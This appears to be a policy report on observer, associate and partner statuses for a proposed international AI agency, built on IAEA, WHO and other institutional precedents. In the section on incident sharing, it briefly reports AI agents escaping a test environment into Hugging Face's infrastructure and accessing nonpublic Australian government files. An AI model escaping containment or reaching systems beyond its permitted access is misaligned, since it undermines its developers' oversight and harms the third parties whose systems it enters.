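# Associate, observer and partner status in an international AI agency

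## What an AI agency would ask of its members, and who would stay outside

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would set safety rules for the most advanced AI systems and check whether developers follow them. Its founders would have to agree on who may join and what to require of members. They would also need something to offer the states that stay out. An AI system trained in one country can do damage in any other, so an agency that dealt only with its members would leave much of the risk unaddressed.

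Older organisations have met the same difficulty by creating statuses between full membership and none. A full member carries all the duties of the founding treaty and can vote in the organisation's governing bodies, such as its assembly, council or board. Observers, associates, partners and adherents have an intermediate status, which gives a state less than this, such as a seat without a vote or a share in some programmes for a fee. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, and the NATO military alliance all have such arrangements. Most of the evidence on how intermediate status works comes from bodies like these, because the AI agency is still a proposal.

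### What the agency would do

Proposals for an international AI agency usually take the IAEA as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency with three main tasks adapted from the IAEA's: writing standards for frontier AI (models at or near the most capable level of the day), monitoring and inspecting its development, and promoting research and sharing the benefits. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and other leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose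 international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Inspection would probably be the most demanding obligation for members, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes several levels of it. At the mildest, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, goes further and monitors whether governments have adopted good rules, and some similar bodies also check whether governments enforce them. At the strictest level, an agency would detect large data centres and send inspectors into them. The 2025 proposal puts the first layer of checks in national law. Governments might have to approve frontier training runs (the long computations that produce a model) in advance, audit data centres and have independent evaluators test a system throughout its training. The agency's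 own auditors would enter the data centres only later. A state that would readily accept self-reporting may balk at admitting those auditors, so the number of willing members depends a good deal on which checks the agency starts with.

Sharing incident reports is less contentious, and recent events have made it urgent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found no access to sensitive personal data. Biometric Update describes both cases in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* In the Australian case, the affected country was not the developer's home country. In October around 400 scientists from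 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to the news agency Report in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

The benefits of membership are the vaguest part. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the summit declaration names no donors, Berliner Zeitung noted in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Access to the models themselves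 would be even harder to guarantee. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An agency's promise of model access would therefore depend on the consent of the developer's home government.

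### What full membership would contain

The terms of full membership follow largely from these tasks. Each one implies something that a member gives and something that it gets.

| Area | What a full member would give | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Annual dues | A vote in the assembly and eligibility for the governing council |
| Standards | Domestic rules that bind its own developers | A say in the standards before they take effect |
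| Inspection | Entry for inspectors to training runs and data centres | Access to the agency's confidential findings |
| Incidents | Prompt reports of serious failures at home | The reports of other members |
| Benefits | Computing power or model access, from those that have it | A share of the computing power, model access and training on offer |

The same membership terms would affect states very differently. Accepting inspection is a large concession for a country with frontier developers, but not for a country with nothing to inspect. A council of fewer states would probably make the day-to-day decisions, and eligibility for a seat matters little to a state that the others never elect.

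An agency would probably guard its confidential findings most closely. A test result that shows how a model can break into a bank's systems helps both the bank's defenders and anyone who wants to rob it. Governments and companies already treat sensitive results differently from those they can publish. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that French President Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2026, agreed to put their non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository. An agency could give every state the public results at no risk, but it would be harder to decide how widely to share the sensitive ones beyond the full members.

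### Three groups of states outside

Three groups of states would stay outside: those without frontier capability (the ability to train models at or near the most capable level), those that could join but reject the duties, and those the members will not admit.

Barbados belongs to the first group. It trains no frontier models, so inspection would place almost no burden on it. Dues or a shortage of officials who can follow technical work might keep it away. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. She agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep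 Singh Gill, said that many governments cannot test the models they import, and that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six, as Global Issues reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A low-dues seat with a right to speak, early warning of incidents and help with testing would meet most of these needs.

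Malaysia shows why "no frontier capability" is too coarse a category. It trains no frontier models either, but its state of Johor has become one of the largest data-centre hubs in Southeast Asia, and a foreign company could in principle carry out a frontier training run there. If the agency offered Malaysia the terms that suit Barbados, a voice and hardly any duties, the agency's inspectors would have no right to enter the data centres, and developers who wanted to avoid inspection would have a reason to rent space in them. The agency would need Malaysia's consent to inspection whether or not Malaysia joined, so Malaysia could reasonably ask for computing time or a vote in return.

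The United States is the most likely example of a state that could join but might refuse the duties. Founders would badly want it as a member, since several of the leading developers are American. Yet neither it nor China, Britain or France was among the signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal at its launch, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. At home, the White House has settled for an accord in which six companies commit to voluntary safety measures, without a formal enforcement mechanism. This doesn't prove that Washington would refuse to join an agency, because nobody has offered it terms. The Treasury secretary did attend Macron's meeting in Paris, and the UN expected a senior US diplomat at Bridgetown. As an observer, however, the United States could listen and speak while its laboratories stayed closed to inspectors, so terms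 that are generous to Barbados would give Washington a loophole. Members would have to ask for something in exchange, such as incident reports or a pledge to apply the agency's standards. Macron has instead suggested making access to markets conditional on agreement to the Paris Call's principles.

Which states fall into the third group depends on who founds the agency. If it grew out of the UN, Taiwan would be the obvious case, because Beijing claims it as its own territory and keeps it out of UN bodies. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an agency tracking where computing power goes would need Taiwan's help. Yet Taiwan might accept every duty in the table and still get no vote. A lower fee or lighter obligations would not solve this; Taiwan needs a way to take part without settling whether it is a state. If Western governments founded the agency instead,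 Russia would be a more likely candidate for exclusion, and members would worry about sharing confidential findings with it. They might let Russian officials attend general debates but withhold the test results.

### How many states are outside now

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, provides the best-known measure of participation in AI governance. It counted which states were parties to seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were in all of them, and 118, most of them in the global South, were in none. Computer Weekly names the seven as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, which make up the G7. Of the UN's 193 members, that leaves 68 in some initiatives but not all. The count excludes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Some of the 118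 may therefore have supported other international texts on AI, though they were absent from the smaller groups where much of the rule-making took place.

A commentary from the think tank Brookings disputes that the figure shows a failure. It argues that the G7 countries had the most advanced AI, the most pressing reason to act and the resources to do it, and that small groups of like-minded states move faster than a universal body. That is a fair explanation of why a few states went first, but it applies less to an agency that inspects. Such an agency needs the cooperation of places like Johor, whose governments are unlikely to cooperate under rules they had no part in writing.

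Participation has widened since 2024, at least in attendance. In September 2025 the General Assembly held a meeting on AI governance that UN Geneva (2025) described as the first in which all 193 member states would have a say. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and other interested parties, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That number can't be subtracted from the advisory body's 118, because the advisory body counted parties to initiatives, while Guterres counted countries at a non-binding meeting. Attending such a meeting is close to having observer status.

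Some states have gone beyond attendance. In July 2026, 29 of them signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal started with the European Commission and the leaders of 20 states, including Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, and by 20 November the number of states had risen to 32.

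In the autumn of 2026 there were many calls for stronger oversight but no treaty founding an agency. The Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to early warning of serious incidents, but they promised only to study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). At Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Three days earlier, Gill had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

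Governments disagree even about how to share AI's benefits. In November a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution that calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few states and companies. The vote was 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). A Chinese resolution on a similar theme had the support of 140 states in 2024. The Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

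As of late November 2026, no international AI agency with powers of inspection exists. Governments that want one still have to write its terms of entry, including whether to offer a status short of full membership. That decision depends partly on whether such a status would draw in states that would otherwise stay out, and whether it would entrench inequality by leaving those states for decades under rules that only others can vote on.

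## Observer, associate, partner and adherent: the rights and duties of each

An observer may attend meetings and can usually speak with permission, but it has no vote and few duties. An associate has some of a member's rights and duties, and often pays a fee. A partner cooperates with an organisation under an agreed programme without joining it. An adherent promises to follow an organisation's rules without having a seat in it, as some states do with the regimes that control exports of sensitive technology.

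The table gives the usual terms. The rows for members, associates and observers are based mainly on the rules of the World Health Organization (WHO), collected in WHO's *Basic Documents* (2020). Partners' terms depend on what they negotiate, and the row for adherents follows from the definition.

| Status | Attend | Speak | Propose | See confidential papers | Vote | Hold office | Pay | Follow the rules | Be inspected | Receive benefits | Lose the status by others' decision |
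|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the treaty provides for it | Yes | Rarely, though others may suspend its vote |
| Associate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | In minor committees at most | In minor committees at most | Yes, often less | In whole or in part | If its terms provide for it | Some | Depends on its terms |
| Observer | Open meetings | With permission | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Only voluntarily | No | Only under a separate treaty | Few | Often |
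| Partner | Agreed meetings | At those meetings | Within the programme | By agreement | No | Rarely | By agreement | The agreed parts | By agreement | Those of the programme | Yes, if members end the programme |
| Adherent | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, by its own pledge | Only under a separate treaty | Few | Rarely |

At WHO, associates have far more rights and duties than observers. They may speak in the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, and in its main committees. They may also put items on the provisional agenda, and they receive every document that members receive. They cannot vote in the Assembly or its main committees or sit on the Executive Board, but they may vote and hold office in most of the smaller committees. They have the same obligations as members, except that WHO takes their status into account when it sets their dues.

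Observer states may attend only the open meetings. They may speak if the president invites them and the meeting consents, and they see non-confidential papers and anything else the director-general chooses to release. In an AI agency, this discretion would allow the director-general to send an observer a warning about a dangerous model within hours, without a vote of the members, or to withhold it.

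The duty to accept inspection does not have to depend on any of these statuses. The IAEA inspects under safeguards agreements, which are separate treaties, and it can conclude one with a state that is not an IAEA member.

### One label, several meanings

The name of a status is a poor guide to its terms. At WHO, as in several other UN agencies, associate membership exists for territories that do not conduct their own foreign relations. Under Article 8 of the 1946 WHO Constitution, the Assembly can admit such a territory when the member or other authority responsible for it applies on its behalf. The territory's representatives should come from "the native population". A sovereign state, however small or poor, can join WHO only as a full member, not as an associate.

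An associate can be a territory, as in the World Health Organization, whose first assembly fixed the rights of associated territories in July 1948. In other organisations it is a sovereign state with partial duties. The United States and Canada became associates of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, the OECD's forerunner, also in 1948. *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* (Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the earliest associated states in a standard dataset on international organisations. The dataset's definition covers countries with limited agreements that let them join in some activities without a vote. The United States was the richest country in the world at the time, so an associate is not necessarily a minor country.

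Whether an observer ranks above a partner depends on the organization. Observers of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, may attend certain public meetings, but only its partners can take part in activities such as military exercises. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia, observers rank higher. They may attend the public meetings of every body, as Hofmann and colleagues note, while "dialogue partners" may attend only where they have signed a memorandum to cooperate. NATO uses the one word "partner" for candidates, troop contributors, donors and countries that only receive its funds.

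States also care about how a label sounds. In the 1960s the UN Secretary-General suggested some form of association for very small states. The Swiss government, then outside the UN, insisted in 1969 that it would not want the same status as a mini-state. In eastern Europe the complaint is about whether a status leads to membership. Chkhikvadze (2026) writes in *Associate Membership* that critics called the EU's earlier cooperation schemes for Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia a "waiting room" because none of them offered a credible path to joining. An AI agency should write the rights and duties of each status into its founding treaty and avoid words that applicants already associate with dependency.

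### Switzerland as an observer by choice

When the UN was founded in 1945, the Swiss government ruled out membership as incompatible with neutrality. Swissinfo points out that Sweden and Austria joined despite being neutral, so Switzerland could have joined too.

Switzerland would have preferred full UN membership with an exemption to observer status. It had once had such an arrangement in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1920 the League excused Switzerland from military action against an aggressor but still required it to take part in economic and financial sanctions, and in 1938 it lifted that requirement as well. After the Second World War a compromise of this kind seemed impossible, according to *Switzerland, Neutrality and the United Nations* (1970). The founders of an AI agency could also keep a reluctant state as a member by excusing it from one duty. If that duty were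 inspection, though, the exemption would remove the main reason for having the state as a member.

The United Nations' *About Permanent Observers* dates the status to 1946, when the Secretary-General accepted Switzerland's designation as a permanent observer. The UN Charter has no provision for observers, so the status rests on practice alone. Switzerland opened a liaison office that year and turned it into a full observer mission in November 1948. The mission kept the government in Bern informed, passed messages in both directions and represented Switzerland in the New York bodies of which the country was a member.

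By 1970 Switzerland was a full member of every UN specialised agency except those that dealt with money and finance. It also belonged to the IAEA and took part in the International Court of Justice. In 1956 it flew 3,800 UN troops from Naples to Egypt at its own expense, and from 1964 it helped pay for the UN peacekeeping force in Cyprus. Swiss ministers had argued for years that the country could do more good outside the UN than inside, but the government dropped the argument in 1969.

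The payments continued until Switzerland joined the UN in 2002. For most of the preceding decade, it was among the ten most generous donors to the UN Population Fund's regular resources (UNFPA, 2002). TagesWoche's *How the UN “Swiss paradox” was resolved* puts Swiss payments to UN agencies, which began before 2002, at around 500 million francs a year, and the country's payments as a UN member at 130 to 140 million. Much of the larger sum went to agencies where Switzerland already had a vote, so it does not show what a state will pay for a seat without a vote. The Population Fund and the Cyprus force are better evidence because Switzerland gave to both as an observer.

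Switzerland needed a referendum to join the United Nations. Voters rejected membership by about three to one in 1986, according to *Foreign relations of Switzerland*. A Plus for Peace's *Switzerland in the United Nations* records that 54.6 percent voted in favour on 3 March 2002, and the country became a member that September. Switzerland was a willing donor with capable officials, but it had stayed an observer for more than half a century because its government and voters preferred that status.

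Switzerland stayed out of the UN's political bodies, where it feared collective sanctions and military action, but joined the technical ones. A state in Switzerland's position would see an AI agency that writes standards as a technical body. If the agency could also punish states for refusing inspection, that state might see it as more like the Security Council.

### Taiwan and the invitation that stopped

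Taiwan had far less control over its status. It first asked to observe the World Health Assembly in 1997 but wasn't invited until 2009, under the name "Chinese Taipei", according to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Urges Support for Taiwan’s World Health Assembly Participation* (2017). It attended every year through 2016. The last invitation came late and for the first time tied Taiwan's participation to the "one China" principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Tsai Ing-wen, who had just won Taiwan's presidency, did not accept that principle.

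Taiwan was not invited to the World Health Assembly in 2017. The Assembly decided on its opening day that Taiwan could not take part, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Taiwan Lobbies For Invitation To World Health Assembly* (2017). A WHO spokesperson later said that the earlier invitations had rested on an understanding between Beijing and Taipei, and that without such an understanding there was no basis for another invitation. It is unclear who had the power to decide. Intellectual Property Watch's *Blocking Taiwan From Joining WHO Affects Global Health Security, Officials Say* reported that a Taiwanese source said the choice belonged to the director-general, while the spokesperson did not answer the question of who decides.

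WHO's rules protect a full member much better. The Assembly may suspend a member's vote and services over unpaid dues or in other exceptional circumstances, but the member keeps its rights until the Assembly decides to do so. Once Taiwan's invitation lapsed, by contrast, its allies had to persuade the Assembly to issue a new one. Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* reported that in May 2026 they failed for the tenth year running. Palau and Paraguay spoke for Taiwan, China and Pakistan spoke against, and the Assembly's president left the proposal off the agenda.

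Associate membership would probably not have helped Taiwan. Under Article 8, the authority responsible for a territory's foreign relations has to apply on its behalf. Beijing claims to be that authority, and Taiwan would concede this disputed claim by letting Beijing apply. If Taipei applied for itself, it would be claiming to run its own foreign relations, and Article 8 covers only territories that do not.

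The two sides disagree about how much harm the exclusion does. Palau's health minister said that it weakens disease surveillance and delays the sharing of information. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), called the claim of any such gap a politically driven lie. It said that Taiwan can exchange health information with WHO without obstruction, and that Beijing had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities in the past year. Both are advocates, and neither statement establishes how quickly a warning would reach Taipei in an outbreak. But even on Beijing's account, Taiwanese experts need its permission to attend, and it could withhold that permission.

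Switzerland's status had little more legal protection than Taiwan's, since no article of the Charter guaranteed it. The Swiss kept their place because no powerful member wanted them out. An AI agency that needed Taiwan's help to track advanced chips could not count on powerful members accepting Taiwan in the same way. It could, however, grant observer status for a fixed term, name the body that may end it and list the permitted grounds. Whoever wanted the observer removed would then have to justify it. If the agency were created through the UN, Beijing would have strong reason to oppose such a clause.

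### What states do with the status they have

Legal rights explain most of what happened to Taiwan, but they leave out much of Switzerland's role at the UN, where it had no vote but paid for part of the work. Hofmann and colleagues argue that research on international organisations also overlooks such contributions. Scholars tend to study members and treat associated states, the study's general term for states with an intermediate status, as passive recipients of other people's rules. Hofmann and colleagues instead examine what these states contribute. They call sustained contributions of money, people or expertise to an organisation "memberness", a term that excludes sitting in on meetings and single donations.

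The study distinguishes three types of contributor. A payroller gives money, troops or equipment and lets the organisation decide how to use them. A sponsor ties its money to projects it chooses. An advisor supplies expertise, but only qualifies if something tangible results, such as a new policy, programme or standard.

Hofmann and colleagues looked for these types in the African Union (AU), NATO and the Organization of American States (OAS), using official documents, earlier research and interviews. Their classification for 2022 follows.

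| Organisation | Associated states | Payrollers | Sponsors | Advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 88 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| NATO | 40 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| Organization of American States | 70 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

Together these are 78 contributors among 198 relationships, about two in five. (Many countries, such as Japan and Sweden, appear under more than one organisation.) So most associated states contribute nothing that meets the study's standard. NATO has the highest share, with 23 of 40, even though its members are rich and guard their secrets closely.

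Non-members can give more money than members and still have little say. From 2007 Australia gave 680 million dollars to NATO's trust fund for the Afghan army, more than a fifth of the total and more than any NATO member except Germany. It sat on the fund's steering committee, where it could check whether the money was well spent but could not choose what it was for. China has given more to the OAS each year since 2015 than some full members, including Nicaragua and Panama. Money given without conditions can also cause problems. When Spain set up a general fund at the OAS, departments competed for it with projects put together at the last minute, and a Spanish evaluation found that some of the plans were unrealistic.

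Sponsors have more influence, because they decide what their money pays for. Germany has given the AU about 622 million dollars since 2004, helped build its human rights court and its early-warning system for conflicts, and placed German staff inside its commission. At the OAS, Swedish money helped turn a pilot scheme in Guatemala into a programme that trained civil society groups. Until then, the OAS had worked mainly with governments, and some members were uncomfortable with the change. Switzerland was the only partner state to co-lead NATO's trust fund against corruption in defence ministries, and a NATO official told the researchers that the Swiss had "quite a big say" in the fund's design.

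The example of Spain is weaker. Hofmann and colleagues present Spain as a sponsor that influenced the AU in favour of its own culture, since Spanish became an official AU language in 2003 although only one member state uses it officially. But the two Spanish aid plans the study describes ran from 2006 to 2012, so that money cannot explain a decision made in 2003.

Advisors need less money. Estonia agreed in 2017 to help the AU build a training programme in digital government. New Zealand helps produce the AU's official handbook, which is useful in an organisation where about half the staff are on short contracts. These are modest forms of influence. Both countries are wealthy, but several Latin American states also advise the AU, so a state does not have to be rich to be an advisor.

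The study shows that a state without a vote can shape an organisation, but not how often this happens, because it discusses the largest contributors, where influence was most likely. Some of its evidence comes from the contributors themselves. For instance, it was the Swiss mission to NATO that described Swiss experts as NATO's "irreplaceable partners". The study also does not explain why a state becomes one type of contributor and not another. It covers regional organisations, most of whose associates could not become members even if they wanted to.

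Of these types, the sponsor should concern an AI agency most. If the United States stayed out to avoid inspection, it could still pay for the agency's research on model testing and choose the topics. Members could limit this influence by accepting outside money only for general use, as the AU does with Norwegian grants, but they might then receive less of it.

A state can also hold status in two rival organisations. Serbia has ties to both NATO and the Collective Security Treaty Organization. NATO members pressed Serbia not to deepen its ties to the latter, and in September 2020 Serbia suspended military exercises with all partners. A state with links to both a Western-led AI agency and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai could come under similar pressure.

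In an undated conference abstract, *Patterns and Purposes of Association Agreements in Regional Organisations*, Burai and Hofmann, two members of the same group, suggest that organisations sign such agreements to attract sponsors, to grant status in return for support on other issues, or to teach outsiders their norms. This is a proposed typology without published results. An agency that wants Malaysia's data centres open to inspection has none of these aims, and would need an agreement built around access.

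Hofmann and colleagues also expect new organisations to be slow to offer such status, because associated states can disrupt arrangements that members have only just agreed. Two of their three cases fit. NATO, founded in 1949, began its partnerships in 1990, and the OAS, founded in 1948, waited until 1971. The AU took only three years, though it replaced an organisation that had existed since 1963. There are clear exceptions outside the study. The UN accepted a Swiss observer within a year of its founding, WHO defined the rights of associates at its first Assembly, and the forerunner of the OECD had the United States and Canada as associates from its first year. Delay is common but not a rule, and the founders of an AI agency could write intermediate statuses into the treaty from the start if they needed particular outsiders badly enough.

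## IAEA observers, and inspection of states that are not members

The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, has provided for non-members from the start. Its first General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, set out their position in the *Permanent Rules of Procedure for the General Conference*. The wording survives as Rule 30 of the *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference*. Any state that belongs to the UN or to one of its specialised agencies, such as WHO, "shall be invited" to the Conference even if it has not joined the IAEA. It may take part, without a vote, in matters that directly concern it.

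Those words give non-members a right that Taiwan never had at WHO, which stopped inviting it. They would not help Taiwan at the IAEA, though, because Taiwan does not belong to the UN or any specialised agency.

Rule 30 gives non-member states little beyond the invitation to attend. Members, the Board of Governors, the Director General and the UN can put items on the agenda, but non-member states cannot. The Director General has to send the draft agenda to members and listed organisations, but does not have to send it to non-member states. The rules also do not define "direct concern", so an observer that wants to speak about the inspection budget, for example, depends on the chair's goodwill. The rules cover only the Conference. The Board, a smaller council that takes most operational decisions, controls attendance at its own meetings. If an AI agency copied Rule 30, Barbados, as a non-member,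 would be guaranteed an invitation to the conference but could not put an attack on one of its banks on the agenda.

### Palestine, an observer since 1976

Palestine has observer status at the IAEA under resolutions written specially for it. The IAEA admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer in 1976, two years after the UN General Assembly did so, and changed the name to "Palestine" in 1989. The Conference set out Palestine's rights in detail in *Participation of Palestine in the Work of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1998).

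Palestine may join the general debate and speak in plenary on any item, but on subjects other than Palestine and the Middle East it must wait until the last member on the list has spoken. It has a right of reply. On Palestinian and Middle East issues, it may raise points of order but cannot challenge the chair's ruling. It may also co-sponsor draft resolutions on these issues, but only a member can ask for a vote on them. Its delegation sits between the non-member states and the other observers. It cannot vote or put forward candidates.

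In September 2023 the Arab states proposed calling Palestine the "State of Palestine" in all IAEA documents and giving it additional rights at the Conference. The members agreed by 92 votes to 5, with 21 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Meeting* (2023). The new rights apply only while Palestine chairs a group of states, as it did in New York in 2019 with the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. Egypt's delegate stressed that the resolution did not try to change Palestine's observer status.

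This restraint probably won votes. Germany, Norway, Singapore and Latvia all supported the resolution and then explained that they were not recognising a Palestinian state. An AI agency could use the same approach with Taiwan, granting it specific rights without taking a position on statehood. But Taiwan, unlike Palestine, could not count on the support of a large majority of members.

The 2023 vote seems to have been the last change to Palestine's rights of participation at the IAEA. In September 2025 the Conference adopted another Arab resolution with 93 votes in favour, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA adopts Egypt-led resolution to boost technical assistance for Palestine* (2025), but it concerned aid, particularly to Gaza. Palestine has gained more at the International Labour Organization, which voted in June 2025 to raise it to "non-member observer state" by 386 votes to 15, with 42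 abstentions, the Qatari news agency QNA reported.

### Inspection rests on a separate treaty

Palestine's comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in July 2023, two months before the IAEA vote. The IAEA checks all nuclear material that a state with such an agreement uses for peaceful purposes. Palestine therefore has the inspection duties of an ordinary member but no vote in the IAEA. These duties are light because Palestine has no nuclear industry.

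The wording of the IAEA Statute allows the agency to inspect states that are not members. Only a "member" may ask the agency to support a nuclear project, but the agency may apply safeguards at the request of "a State".

The Statute permits such inspections but does not require any state to accept them. The duty to accept them comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Article III obliges each of these states, including those that are not IAEA members, to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. Talks should begin by the day a state joins the treaty, and the agreement should be in force within 18 months. Palestine joined in 2015, and its agreement came at least six years late. The treaty has no automatic penalty for delay.

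A state can also be an IAEA member and largely avoid inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency but never joined the NPT. They admit inspectors only to the facilities listed in their agreements, often because a foreign supplier of reactors or fuel required inspection. Israel allows inspection of a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not of its nuclear complex at Dimona. The table gives an example of each combination.

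| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement in operation | Inspection of listed facilities only, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **IAEA member** | Kazakhstan | Israel |
| **Not an IAEA member** | Palestine | North Korea |

The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) belong in the same category as Israel. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but they voluntarily place some of their civilian facilities under them.

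A comprehensive agreement does not guarantee access, either. Iran is an IAEA member and has such an agreement, but the agency has been unable to visit key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

North Korea's history shows how much the separate treaty matters. It left the IAEA in June 1994 but remained in the NPT, and the agency held that the safeguards agreement still bound it. Because the duty to accept inspections did not depend on membership, inspectors stayed for more than eight years after North Korea left the agency, though they never had all the access they wanted. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT as well.

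Taiwan is hard to place in the table. In 1971 the IAEA stopped accepting Taipei as the representative of China, but its inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under agreements from that period, one of which includes the United States, Taiwan's main nuclear supplier. The Statute allows this because it lets the agency apply safeguards to an arrangement between two parties at their request. This is the most useful IAEA precedent for an AI agency that wanted Taiwan's help to track chips, because inspections have continued for half a century without settling whether Taiwan is a state. It would be harder to repeat, because Beijing did not join the IAEA until 1984 and so could not oppose the arrangement as a member when it began.

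Under the IAEA's standard text for comprehensive agreements, a non-member must reimburse the agency in full for inspecting it, whereas members share the cost of their inspections through the agency's budget. The agency also has fewer ways to penalize a non-member that breaks the rules. The Board can report any offender to the Security Council and cut off assistance. If the offender is a member, the Conference can also suspend its membership rights, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

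### Reserved seats on the Board

Full members of the IAEA do not have equal standing. The Board has 35 seats, and the Statute reserves some of them for technical leaders. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including uranium production. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members by region for two-year terms.

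Elected states cannot keep their seats in the same category after one term, while the outgoing Board can designate the same states every year. The Statute has no test for "most advanced", so the states already on the Board decide which states qualify. A designated state does not have to accept full inspection. India, for example, has regularly held a designated seat despite staying out of the NPT.

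These seats matter because the Board judges whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States submitted the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. If the Board took up Palestine's compliance, Palestine would have no vote, but most full members would have no vote in the same position either, because the great majority are not on the Board at any given time.

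Reserved seats could help an AI agency attract the United States and China, which might hesitate to join if they had to win an election among states with no frontier developers. The agency could improve on the IAEA's version by reserving seats only for states that open their laboratories to inspection.

### Members that could not stand for election

Some full members have been unable to compete for even the elected seats. The Statute names eight regions but has no procedure for assigning members to them. Informal regional groups do this instead, and they also nominate the candidates. They admit new members by consensus, so one objector can keep a state out.

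In August 2023, 17 IAEA members belonged to no group. They could vote at the General Conference and had to pay dues. But according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA*, they could not compete on equal terms for the Board, nominate candidates for leading posts or join the regional consultations that shape the main decisions.

Kazakhstan was one of the 17. It joined the IAEA in 1994, produces more uranium than any other country and hosts an international reserve of reactor fuel. It campaigned in the name of "sovereign equality", the principle on which the Statute bases membership. In September 2023 it won an IAEA resolution urging the groups to be more flexible, which passed by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions.

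A year later the members debated why so many applications had still failed, as the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024) shows. Kazakhstan's delegate, Mukhtar Tileuberdi, said some states feared a longer wait for a Board seat, some wanted to protect a privileged position and some held grudges. Russia's delegate complained that members of his own Eastern Europe Group had blocked applicants without explanation. Israel, a member since 1957, said the Middle East and South Asia Group had rejected it. Iran defended the groups' right to choose and supported only applicants that were parties to the NPT, a condition Israel does not meet.

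Kazakhstan argued that it could bypass the groups, since the Statute mentions only geographical areas, and it reserved the right to nominate itself. Argentina's delegate warned that candidacies outside the groups would take a great deal of time. The existing system had just allowed the Conference to fill the Board quickly, which is a real advantage, but it disadvantaged the states excluded from the groups.

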